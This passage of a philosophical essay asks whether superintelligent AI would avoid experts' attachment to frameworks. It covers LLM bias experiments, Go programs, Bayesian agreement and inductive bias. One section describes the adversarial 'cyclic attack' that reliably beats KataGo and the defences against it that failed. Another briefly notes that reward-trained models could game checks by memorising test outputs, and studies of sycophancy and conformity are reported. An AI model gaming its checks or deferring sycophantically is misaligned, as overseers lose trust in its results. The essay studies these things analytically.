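The sunk-cost experiments are the best evidence for Mabrok's third reply. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B whether to continue projects with poor prospects, and varied whether the prompt mentioned earlier investment. Mentioning it made no difference in nine of twelve conditions and changed the model's choices by less than two percentage points in the other three, compared with about 35 points for people. The model's task was easy, since the prompts said outright that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. But most of Arkes and Blumer's students carried on even though they also had a plain reason to stop.

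*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports a similar result with OpenAI's o4-mini. It used an investment task in which people tend to put more money into a failing division if they chose it themselves. The model had $20 million to split between two divisions. On average, it gave the failing division $4.65 million when it had originally chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. So responsibility for the mistake made the model slightly more willing to cut its losses.

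The same model behaved very differently in other settings. When two copies discussed the investment as equals, they escalated their commitment in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. Barkett and colleagues then told the model to play a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years and whose stock options depended on it. He was also going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. The model gave this failing division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

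A machine has no career, but this experiment suggests that a prompt can make it act as if it had one. But the model may simply have been playing its part accurately, since an executive with options in a division has a selfish reason to fund it. The discussion between equals is harder to explain this way, though it too involved only one model, from early 2025.

Studies of models acting alone disagree about sunk costs. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Malberg and colleagues that language models recommended continuing with failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs. Kraishan took his questions from the collection Malberg's team had built, but his models tended to do the opposite. Newer models may have improved, but he tested this bias with only five questions, and a different five might have given a different result.

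### Deference

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with what its user seems to believe. Bose notes that researchers trace it to training on people's preferences, which teaches a model to give answers that people rate highly. A sycophantic model with no bias toward any framework could still tell a physicist that hers is right.

Bose's own experiment tested pressure from a group rather than from a user. Bose copied Solomon Asch's study, in which people judged the length of a line after several others had given the same wrong answer. About a third of Asch's participants went along with the group. Bose ran the test on gpt-oss-120B and two of Meta's Llama models, with scripted answers in place of the group. When the prompt presented the task as routine, the models almost never conformed.

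When the prompt described the task as a replication of Asch's experiment, the Llama models still ignored the group, but gpt-oss-120B conformed 83% of the time. In these answers it gave the correct length and then wrote that it was following the consensus. Framing also had almost no effect on it until the prompt named the study, and then the effect was large. The model seems to have learned how people behave in these experiments and to reproduce that behaviour when the prompt names one, although Bose can't rule out that it took the name as an instruction.

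This makes it harder to separate content from mechanism. Descriptions of human bias are part of the content that a model learns, and the right prompt can apparently make the model behave as they describe. People often ask a model to answer as a leading expert. If that also brings out the expert's attachments, they could bring back the entrenchment they hoped to avoid, though none of these experiments tested that.

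Bose's result also doesn't show that models resist pressure from their users. Comparing lines is easy, and another study he cites found substantial conformity on reasoning problems, with more conformity when the majority was larger.

### Training against checked answers

Most of the habits above could come from imitating text, but developers also train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Because the program checks only the answers, the model will come to use an unfashionable method more if it gives the right answer more often, even if every textbook the model read advised against it. For checkable questions, this is a better reason to expect machines to escape human habits than the fact that they have no careers to protect.

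Training after the imitation stage can change a model's biases, though not always for the better. Kraishan cites Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that intuitive errors in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. He also cites Itzhak and colleagues, who found that training models to follow instructions can introduce new biases. Neither study isolates the effect of reinforcement learning on checked answers. Jang and colleagues cite a study that comes closer, in which Yue and colleagues found that such training made models reach correct answers more efficiently but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

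Training could explain that narrowing. Suppose a model practises on thousands of competition problems, nearly all of them standard. When a condition looks odd, the model has usually misread the problem, so it gets more answers right by assuming the usual version. That habit would lead it to a wrong answer when the odd condition is real. This may be what happened with the infertile rabbits, though Jang and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish the cause.

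The training also rewards anything else that passes the check. If a program is tested only on whether it gives the right output on ten examples, a model could learn to store the ten outputs without solving the general problem. Similarly, a model rewarded for predictions that match existing data could learn to patch an old theory when a new one would be better. Nobody has a program that can check an answer in ethics, so the reward there has to come from people's ratings or from a model that imitates those ratings, which brings back the human opinions that reinforcement learning was supposed to get past.

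### The weakness in superhuman Go programs

The clearest example of a blind spot that no human expert shares comes from the board game Go. By 2022, the best Go programs were far stronger than any human. One of them, KataGo, had learned mainly by playing against itself, so human habits influenced it much less than they influence a language model. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

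The adversaries won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, even though they didn't play Go well. Their most reliable method was what later work calls a cyclic attack. KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the adversary's stones, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo fails to detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training of the adversary. Human experts could also learn it and beat the programs consistently without a computer's help.

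KataGo's training probably explains the weakness. Self-play rewards moves that beat the current version of the program, and if that version never tries to exploit ring-shaped groups, the program doesn't learn to defend them. A strong human player would have seen the threat, because people understand in general terms what makes a group of stones safe. KataGo judged almost every position in normal play better than strong human players do, but it judged this one much worse.

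Later attempts to fix the vulnerability had limited success. Wang and colleagues found that it remained in versions of KataGo trained against their attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on positions constructed by hand to show the attack, repeated rounds in which attacker and defender each adapted to the other, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the cyclic one, so the programs had learned to handle particular examples of it but not how to defend against it in general.

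## When commitment to a framework is useful

Entrenchment is sometimes a defect, as when the chess masters overlooked a win they knew, and the argument assumes that a better mind would drop it. But a specialist might also stay in her framework because the drawbacks of switching would outweigh the benefits, because nobody can learn without assumptions, or because her field is better off if somebody keeps working on an unpopular theory. If these are good reasons, a superintelligence could have them too, and could end up committed to frameworks of its own.

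### Past costs and future costs

Suppose the physicist who has spent thirty years on perturbation theory is partway through a research programme, and that we can measure effort and results in the same units. Finishing the programme would take 10 units of effort and yield results worth 15, a net gain of 5. Switching to a rival framework would take 30, mostly for learning it, and yield 25, a net loss of 5. She should therefore stay with the old programme. Whether she has already put 10 units into it or 10,000 doesn't matter, because she can't get them back either way.

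Someone influenced by the sunk-cost effect would also stay, but for a bad reason. We could distinguish the two cases by reducing the cost of switching. Below 20, switching nets more than 5, so a physicist who considers only future costs should switch. If she still refuses, her past investment may be the reason.

Now suppose a machine faces the same choice but loses only 5 by learning the new framework. Switching nets 20, so it should switch. The machine hasn't reasoned any better than she has, since both chose the option with the higher net value. They chose differently because learning was easier for the machine. So a machine could find things that experts miss even if the experts have made no mistake.

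Copying makes the difference larger. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that people can copy what one machine has learned directly into another. If learning the framework takes 30 units of effort, a hundred physicists would need 3,000 units in total, while a hundred copies of one system would need only 30, plus a little for the copying. Griffiths also notes that exploring is worth more to those who have longer to use what they learn. A physicist five years from retirement might never gain enough from switching frameworks to justify the effort, although her student would.

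Evidence from real physicists fits this picture. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) found that physicists who specialized in one area tended to stay in it. It also found that social contacts mattered more for moves between areas with little in common, perhaps because contacts make unfamiliar material easier to learn. These findings are only associations, and habit could explain the first as easily as the difficulty of switching areas could.

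Mabrok acknowledges that the effort of switching frameworks can outweigh the improvement a new one offers, and uses this to explain how declining research programmes outlast better rivals. He treats this effort as a barrier for science to overcome, but it may be a good reason for an individual scientist to stay with the current framework. Even if a machine could learn a new framework easily, somebody would have to develop it first, and a field that adopts it may need new textbooks, software and instruments.

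### Shortcuts for limited minds

Thinking has costs too, since time spent on one problem is unavailable for others. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, use this to define the best shortcut for a given mind. Among the strategies that the mind can carry out, it is the one with the highest value of

expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort.

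They call a mind that uses such strategies resource-rational. Suppose a person can choose one of seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second one she looks at pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so she takes it without looking at the other five. One of them might have paid more, but if looking would take more time and effort than the likely gain is worth, she was right to stop.

This gives a more charitable reading of the chess experiments. In an ordinary game, a win in five moves counts the same as a win in three, so a player loses nothing by taking the first winning line that comes to mind. Lieder and Griffiths note that some apparent biases arise because laboratory tasks differ from the situations people have adapted to. The players who missed the shorter win did try to find it, but they may have been searching in a way that works well in most games.

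This idea can be taken too far and used to excuse every bias as an efficient shortcut. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, warns that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes move from using the idea as a research method to claiming that people are resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know to what extent people are. A shortcut that works best overall can still give the wrong answer in a particular case, so premise 1 could be true even if every expert used her time perfectly.

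The best shortcut also depends on the limits of the mind that uses it. Lieder and Griffiths say researchers may need to redo the analysis if a person's resources change enough, and a machine's resources are very different from a person's. Griffiths traces much of human intelligence to three limits: short lives, a single brain with fixed capacity, and the inability to copy knowledge directly from one brain to another.

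His example is the Rubik's cube. Computers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, which never takes more than 20 moves, but the solutions fill a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. A scientific framework is partly like the booklet, because people have to remember and teach it. A machine could use a framework that is harder to remember and teach, and find shorter routes to answers.

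But there are vastly more possible theories than positions of a cube, and no machine could search them all. Even a superintelligence would need shortcuts for deciding which ideas to pursue and when to stop looking, and these would sometimes lead it to miss something. We can expect its shortcuts to differ from ours and probably to be better on most problems.

### Mitchell's objection

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that anyone can remove the biases from an intelligent mind and keep its intelligence intact. She argues that nothing known in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" separable from the emotions and cultural biases that shape human thought. She draws on research into embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body. The brain structures that control thought are closely linked to those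 that control the senses and movement, and people seem to build many of their abstract concepts out of physical ones.

If she is right, premise 2 may require something impossible. A mind with no attachments might also lack the common sense that scientists use to judge which results matter.

However, her evidence is about people. Human thought and emotion evolved together in one body, so it isn't surprising that they are hard to separate in people. This doesn't show that engineers couldn't build one without the other. Mitchell is more cautious in her conclusion, where she calls it an open question how far biases and other aspects of cognition can be separated.

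Experiments on language models suggest that the answer depends on the bias. Bose's model hardly reacted to past spending and still understood the choice it faced, so at least in that test, reasoning about projects did not require the sunk-cost effect. Anchoring has been much harder to remove. Language models have acquired a good deal of common sense since Mitchell wrote, but they learned it from human text, which is full of human bias. Her objection is therefore more plausible for systems trained this way than for a self-taught program like KataGo.

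### Why every learner needs a bias

Even a mind with no emotions or culture would need an inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, make this precise. According to one of them, every learner averages 50% on yes-or-no questions it hasn't seen, across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally.

Suppose a learner knows whether each of ten materials conducts electricity and has to predict whether an eleventh does. For every possible world in which the first ten gave those results and the eleventh conducts, there is an otherwise identical world in which the eleventh doesn't. If all these worlds are equally likely, any method of prediction, including a superintelligence's, is right in exactly half of them.

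Choosing a learning method by its track record still requires an assumption about what the world is like. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists who have the same favourite learning methods but choose between them differently. The theorem gives no reason in advance to prefer either scientist's conclusion. Even the standard test of a method, on data it wasn't trained on, must rest on such an assumption.

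Some learners are still better than others in practice. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the theorem's average covers mostly worlds with no pattern at all. They measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. Most long strings have no program much shorter than themselves. At most about one in eight million can be shortened by 24 bits, the space three letters usually take up on a computer.

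Real data are much more orderly, and modern learners are suited to that order. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks still fit the correct labels more easily than random ones, although the tables had nothing to do with pictures. Language models also assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, even before any training. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue on theoretical grounds that one general preference for simplicity can succeed on all problems with enough structure.

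So a superintelligence would need a bias, but not necessarily the one physicists have. Mabrok replies similarly to critics who use the theorems to defend current science. He says that natural laws give scientific problems a structure, that some ways of searching are better for such problems, and that there is no reason to think the historical way is among them. The last claim seems too strong. Physicists have used their frameworks to make successful predictions for centuries, which is some reason to think that their biases fit the world, though other biases may fit it better.

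A framework can also be a good choice without being final. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues that many learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that the user chooses. We can then ask whether the algorithm does as well as possible given that model. Similarly, perturbation theory can be an excellent method if the corrections are small, but whether they are small is a separate question.

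More data can make up for a weaker bias. A child has to learn what a tiger looks like from a few examples, so she needs strong assumptions, whereas engineers can often give a machine more examples. This might let a superintelligence be less committed to its frameworks than people are. But Griffiths mentions particle physics and cosmology as sciences where data are very limited. Even a superintelligence would have to rely heavily on its assumptions in those fields, where people also hope for a new framework.

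### Persistence and the division of labour

A choice that is reasonable for one scientist may be bad for a field if everybody makes it. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that resistance to new ideas is useful. If scientists gave up a framework at the first failed prediction, they would never find out which failures were serious and which came from a faulty instrument. New frameworks also need stubborn supporters, because at first they usually explain less than the old ones. Mabrok reports that Taha spent years on the history and philosophy of mechanics, without publishing anything from it, before arriving at his new theory of lift.

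The philosopher Philip Kitcher turned this into a problem about dividing up work. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) begins with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials gave off. Almost every chemist in Europe favoured the theory in the early 1770s, but it had been abandoned by 1804. An essay on the paper, *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, quotes Kitcher's description of how perfectly rational chemists would have behaved. They would all have believed in phlogiston until shortly after noon on April 23, 1787, and then all followed its critic Antoine Lavoisier once the evidence tipped slightly.

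Kitcher thinks the community would do better to split its efforts. Suppose exactly one of two theories is right, the first has a 60% chance of being right given the evidence, and five chemists are enough to work out whichever is right. Ten chemists who all work on the first theory have a 60% chance of success, but they are certain to succeed if five work on each.

But people can work on the less likely theory without believing it. A chemist could accept the 60% and still choose the other theory because fewer people are competing to develop it. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that institutions can also bring about a good division of labor, so a field doesn't have to leave it to chance and individual ambition. Stubborn belief can also keep people working on a theory, but they may not notice when it has failed.

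Zollman (2007) used computer simulations to show how a scientific field can give up on a good idea too early. The simulated scientists learn from their own and their colleagues' results. For example, they might be comparing two treatments, with each scientist testing whichever one currently looks better to her. If the better treatment happens to do badly in some trials and everyone hears about it, everyone drops it, and no new results arrive to correct the mistake. Scientists who haven't heard keep testing it. Zollman found that communities whose members saw fewer of their colleagues' results were sometimes more reliable, although they took longer to reach the right answer.

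Zollman (2009) applied the idea to stomach ulcers. Early in the twentieth century, some doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but this hypothesis fell out of favour, particularly after a large 1954 study found no bacteria. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Researchers who went back to the papers of the time dispute that the free flow of information caused the hypothesis to be abandoned, so the case supports the model less than it appears to.

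The model's result also depends on its settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) tested the model and found that limiting communication helped mainly when the problem was hard to learn about, for example because the two options were nearly equally good. The finding that communities benefit from trying several options before they settle on one is more robust. But they must settle eventually, and Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever preserves diversity can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

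### Replacing many researchers with one system

Human scientists naturally pursue different ideas because they have different teachers, tastes and rivalries. Suppose each of 100 physicists independently has a 2% chance of taking up some neglected formalism. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. If 100 copies of one system replaced them, and all judged the formalism the same way, the chance that any copy took it up would be 2%.

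Real copies wouldn't be quite so uniform, since people can give them different instructions and their answers vary somewhat by chance. Someone could also assign five copies to the neglected formalism. Copies have no careers to risk on an approach that will probably fail, so machines might divide scientific labour better than people do.

A single system might even keep considering rival theories by itself. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated agents that each gave some degree of support to both the phlogiston theory and the oxygen theory. The evidence favoured phlogiston for 80 rounds and then favoured oxygen, but only four of the 24 agents could see the change clearly. When the agents told each other which theory they favoured, the other 20 became almost certain of the oxygen theory. When they shared only their predictions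 under each theory, the 20 moved towards it more slowly than with no communication.

This suggests that a good reasoner can keep considering several theories without being stubborn about any of them. But Hallgren and colleagues supplied both theories in advance, and they didn't test whether it helps to keep a theory that currently looks worse. They say it is an open question how far language models can maintain rival theories. A model that combined everything it read into one account might refine that account without detecting that a rival explained the data better.

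Assigning copies to different theories also doesn't give them different judgement. They would probably overlook the same possibilities when listing theories and make the same mistakes when reading the results. The cyclic attack on KataGo would work as well against a thousand copies as against one. Fast communication could make this worse. Griffiths counts the inability to copy knowledge between brains as a human limitation, but in Zollman's model slow communication sometimes keeps a good theory from being abandoned after an unlucky result. Machines that shared every result at once could all abandon the theory, unless somebody had told a few of them to keep testing it.

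## When evidence makes capable reasoners agree

Premise 4 is that other superintelligences would find the same truths. If capable minds can start from different assumptions, they will agree only where evidence can overcome the differences, as it can for many factual questions. The physicist who gave a new formalism a 1% chance and the machine that gave it 20% were still far apart after one result, at about 9% and 71%. Two more results of the same strength would raise their estimates to about 91% and 99.6%.

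### How evidence changes odds

Those numbers come from Bayes's rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. When new evidence comes in, a reasoner asks how many times more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other. This number is the likelihood ratio, and she multiplies her old odds by it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose several people want to know whether a coin is fair. Under hypothesis A the chance of heads is 0.5, and under hypothesis B it is 0.75. Each head is therefore 1.5 times as likely under B as under A, and each tail is half as likely. They toss the coin 100 times and get 75 heads. The likelihood ratio is 1.5⁷⁵ × 0.5²⁵, or about 480,000 to 1 in favour of B. How confident each person should now be in B depends on how likely they thought B was before the tosses.

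| Odds before the tosses | Odds after the tosses | Probability of B after the tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 480,000 to 1 for B | 99.9998% |
| 99 to 1 for A | 4,850 to 1 for B | 99.98% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 for A | 2 to 1 for A | 32% |
| B has zero probability | No change | 0% |

The person who began at a million to one still favours A, but another 20 tosses with 15 heads would bring her to odds of more than 6 to 1 for B. The person who gave B zero probability will stay at zero whatever the tosses show, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

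The first two people's odds differ by a factor of 99 both before and after the tosses. Evidence can't change that factor as long as they agree on how likely each result is under each hypothesis. But both are now so close to certainty that they would make the same bets.

### Different starting points, same data

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general version of this result. In *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, Parmigiani (2012) sums it up as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

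More exactly, the theorem concerns two reasoners with different priors who watch the same endless stream of data. "Not too opinionated" means that neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Under the theorem, each reasoner must be certain (with probability 1) that the largest gap between their probabilities, across all claims about the future, will shrink towards zero.

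QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* shows how fast two reasoners can come to agree. It simulates a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, which a sceptic initially expects to land heads about 11% of the time and an optimist 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. But they still disagree about the coin's exact bias, and so about claims such as "more than 64% of all later tosses will be heads". The largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any claim about future tosses has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. That gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to 0.01 would take roughly 340,000 tosses. Two machines might likewise soon agree on what to expect next but take far longer to agree on the finer details of a theory.

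Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that the theorem's condition assumes a great deal of initial agreement, and that rationality doesn't require reasoners to meet it. Keeping an open mind isn't enough to satisfy the condition either. If a quantity could take any value between 0 and 1, there are too many values for a reasoner to give each a positive probability, so she has to give most of them zero. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) shows that if we pick two priors at random, in a very broad sense of "random", there is no chance that the two reasoners will come to agree even about the next toss.

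Superintelligences wouldn't get their priors at random, though. If people trained them on data from the same world, their priors might be fairly similar. *Compatible Measures and Merging* also shows that forecasts of the near future can converge in many cases where Blackwell and Dubins's condition fails.

The theorem is also about what the reasoners expect, and a reasoner can be certain of something that doesn't happen. The philosopher Clark Glymour made this complaint about a related theorem, saying it shows only that rational Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth.

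Real reasoners have limited data, so the same evidence can push them further apart. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, one polling expert gives a party a 42% chance of winning an election and another gives it 58%. They then learn who won each party's primary. The first expert thinks this party has picked its weaker candidate and the other party its stronger one, so she lowers her estimate to 33%. The second thinks the reverse and raises the 58% estimate to 67%. Neither has made a mistake; they diverge because they disagree about which side the evidence favours. Two superintelligences could diverge in the same way over an odd measurement if one trusted the theory and the other trusted the instrument, so their disagreement wouldn't show that either was faulty.

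### Same starting point, different data

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people share a prior and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know the two probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

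In his illustration, two people start by thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private. The first gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the second gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Agreement is harder to reach if neither knows how many tosses the other made. Someone who saw three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3, so each has to guess how much evidence is behind the other's number. Even so, Aumann's result implies that if they keep announcing their revised numbers, they will eventually announce the same one. Knowing each other's estimates isn't enough to guarantee agreement. Aumann constructs a case in which one person's estimate is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. They can go on disagreeing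 because the second person isn't sure that the first knows her estimate.

The conversation Aumann imagines can be short, even though people with different opinions often talk for years without agreeing. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proved that two reasoners with a common prior can probably bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging about 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. To get within 0.1, they would need on the order of a hundred bits. He concludes that the real obstacle to agreement is that people start from different priors.

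Nayebi (2025) points out in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that we can't expect an AI to share a prior with every person it works with, since even two people are unlikely to share one. His method lets reasoners agree without a common prior, but the number of messages they must exchange can grow in proportion to the number of possible situations, which is about a trillion for a task with 40 yes-or-no features.

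Perhaps ideal reasoners would have the same prior anyway. Aumann mentions an argument by the economist John Harsanyi that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aaronson similarly reasons that if two people's priors differ because of their teachers or their genes, each has to ask why the accidents that shaped hers should count for more. A machine might ask the same about its designers' choices. But a machine could doubt its prior without knowing which one to adopt instead, so two machines that doubted theirs could move to different ones.

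Even where Aumann's theorem applies, the reasoners may agree on something false. In his coin example, the two people settle on 1/2, which is the right response to one head and one tail, but the coin might land heads 75% of the time. Aaronson sets aside whether the agreed estimate matches reality, and notes that two people who ignored all their evidence and both answered 1/2 would agree without communicating. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the conditions under which the agreed estimate is approximately correct as an open question. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who tell each other only which action looks best. They reach agreement, but its value falls exponentially with the amount of communication the problem requires.

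Two copies of one system would come closest to meeting Aumann's conditions because they start with the same prior, but they would agree even if that prior were bad.

### Theories that fit the same evidence

Suppose a third hypothesis about the coin, C, gives heads the same 0.75 chance as B but adds that every toss creates a second universe that nobody can ever detect. Every result is as likely under C as under B, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. A reasoner who starts at 10 to 1 for B over C will still be at 10 to 1 after a billion tosses. Two superintelligences that started with different odds between B and C would keep them forever, even while agreeing about every toss.

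Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about predictions of the data. In Nielsen and Stewart's version, the evidence has to eventually settle every question the reasoners are interested in, and no number of coin tosses settles whether there is a second universe.

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory when it fits a rival equally well. In David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, for example, particles always have definite positions, while in the standard version they generally don't. The two versions give the same predictions for ordinary laboratory experiments, and physicists who know both still disagree about which to believe.

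More often, rival hypotheses fit the same evidence only for now. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, the ones first examined after that date will be blue.

B also has a grue-like rival, on which the chance of heads is 0.75 for the first 100 tosses and 0.25 after that. The 100 tosses can't distinguish it from B. Another 20 probably would, but they wouldn't distinguish B from a hypothesis on which the switch comes after toss 120. Some rival of this kind always remains, so a reasoner has to give such hypotheses less weight than B from the start, which is one reason every learner needs an inductive bias.

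Another difficulty comes from theories that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they knew of when the evidence supported equally well at least one other theory that nobody had thought of yet. For instance, physicists in 1800 couldn't compare Newton's theory of gravity with general relativity, although everything they had observed fits both.

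Suppose the coin's 75 heads came in a strict repeating pattern of three heads and then a tail. The results would be more than a trillion trillion times as likely under a hypothesis that predicts this pattern as under B. A reasoner who compared only A and B would miss that hypothesis and end up almost certain of B.

A superintelligence could help a lot here, because it could think of many more hypotheses than people do and check them all against the existing data. But it couldn't think of every possible hypothesis, so near-certainty about the best one it had considered wouldn't show that it had considered the true one.

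Scientific realists, who hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, reply that theories can be judged on more than how well they fit the data. They argue, for example, that a good theory also predicts things it wasn't built to explain. In 1818 Siméon Poisson worked out that if Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light was right, the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Poisson thought this was absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a completely mistaken theory had led to that prediction.

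Physicists at the time also believed that light waves travelled through a substance called the ether. Later physicists gave up the ether but kept much of the mathematics, and many realists conclude that the mathematics was the true part. Mabrok notes that physicists similarly kept differential equations when they gave up determinism in quantum mechanics, but he takes this as a sign that scientists have explored only a small region of the possible frameworks. It is hard to tell from history alone who is right, because every physicist learned from earlier ones. If a machine that had never read any physics arrived at the same equations, that would be good evidence for the realists.

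B and C make all the same predictions, though, so realists have to rely on simplicity to choose between them. C is B with an undetectable universe added, so B seems more likely to be true.

### Simplicity and the language of description

Goodman's example also shows why simplicity is hard to define. "Grue" seems complicated to us because its definition mentions a date. Suppose "bleen" means blue if first examined before that date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need the date to define "green", which would mean "grue if first examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

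Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is the best-known attempt to make simplicity exact. It works as follows:

1. List every computer program that could produce a stream of data.
2. Give each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A 100-bit program thus starts out 1,024 times as likely as a 110-bit one.
3. Discard the programs whose output conflicts with the data so far.
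4. Predict what comes next by letting the remaining programs vote according to their weights.

No physical computer could do this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce output. But it describes an ideal reasoner that is almost completely open-minded. Because this reasoner gives some weight to every pattern a program can produce, it would notice the three heads and a tail.

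However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose theory X takes 100 bits and theory Y takes 110. In another language that has a built-in command for Y's main idea, X might take 105 bits and Y 95. The first language favours X by 1,024 to 1, and the second favours Y by the same amount. Solomonoff's method gives no rule for choosing between the languages.

The effect of the language is limited. Anyone can write a program that translates one language into the other, so switching languages lengthens a theory's shortest description by at most the length of that translator. Evidence can therefore eventually overcome the choice of language wherever two theories predict different things. The 100 coin tosses favoured B by about 19 bits. If a strange language gave A an advantage of 1,000 bits, an enormous bias, about 5,300 such tosses would cancel it. But the tosses don't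 favour either B or C over the other, so the choice between them still depends on the language. Two superintelligences that described the world in sufficiently different languages could disagree about B and C forever, and each could correctly say that it had chosen the simpler theory in its own language.

### How far thought can replace data

If evidence makes reasoners agree, it matters how much of it a superintelligence would need. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story, that it would need very little. The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and people like Einstein are one in a thousand.

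One night some stars begin to brighten or dim, one star per second, and each change conveys one bit. After about six weeks people have received about four million bits, which form a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that. Physicists work out from these pictures that the senders live in a five-dimensional universe, and then how objects move there. By the fifth picture they know almost exactly what to expect. People later discover that the senders are slow and rather unintelligent, and eventually outwit them.

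Yudkowsky argues that a machine could spend the equivalent of many years thinking about each frame of a video. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a serious hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that a reasoner can't expect one bit of data to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But four million bits could in principle single out one possibility from an astronomically large number, and people fall far short of that limit.

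A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replies that most bits aren't useful. The machine would learn a great deal from the first few frames, perhaps including that objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple accelerates steadily. After that, each new frame mostly repeats information the machine already has. He compares this to taking photographs with the lens cap on, where a better camera wouldn't help.

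A falling apple also shows very little about what causes the fall. To learn that masses attract each other, the machine would have to separate that attraction from every other effect. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that in ten seconds each would move about a billionth of a metre, and a slight breeze would move them much further. In the eighteenth century Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball and a delicate balance shut away from draughts to measure the force. From the video alone, the machine might reasonably conclude that apples don't attract each other at all. titotal adds that the pictures of an apple and some grass in his article were made with graphics software that had no gravity programmed into it.

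The two writers disagree less than they seem to, because titotal is mostly attacking a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky makes. A machine can think of general relativity without any special data. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry the theory needs decades before Einstein used it. But the falling apple is almost equally likely under Newton's theory and Einstein's, so seeing it hardly changes the machine's odds between them. The odds would change if it learned that Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, or that the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, but astronomers needed telescopes to find out both.

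Something similar happens in the story, where brilliant physicists think about the first picture for years and end up with two rival theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture, two minutes of new data, rule one of them out. Thinking solves part of Stanford's problem by adding theories to the list, but it isn't enough to choose between theories that fit everything anyone has seen.

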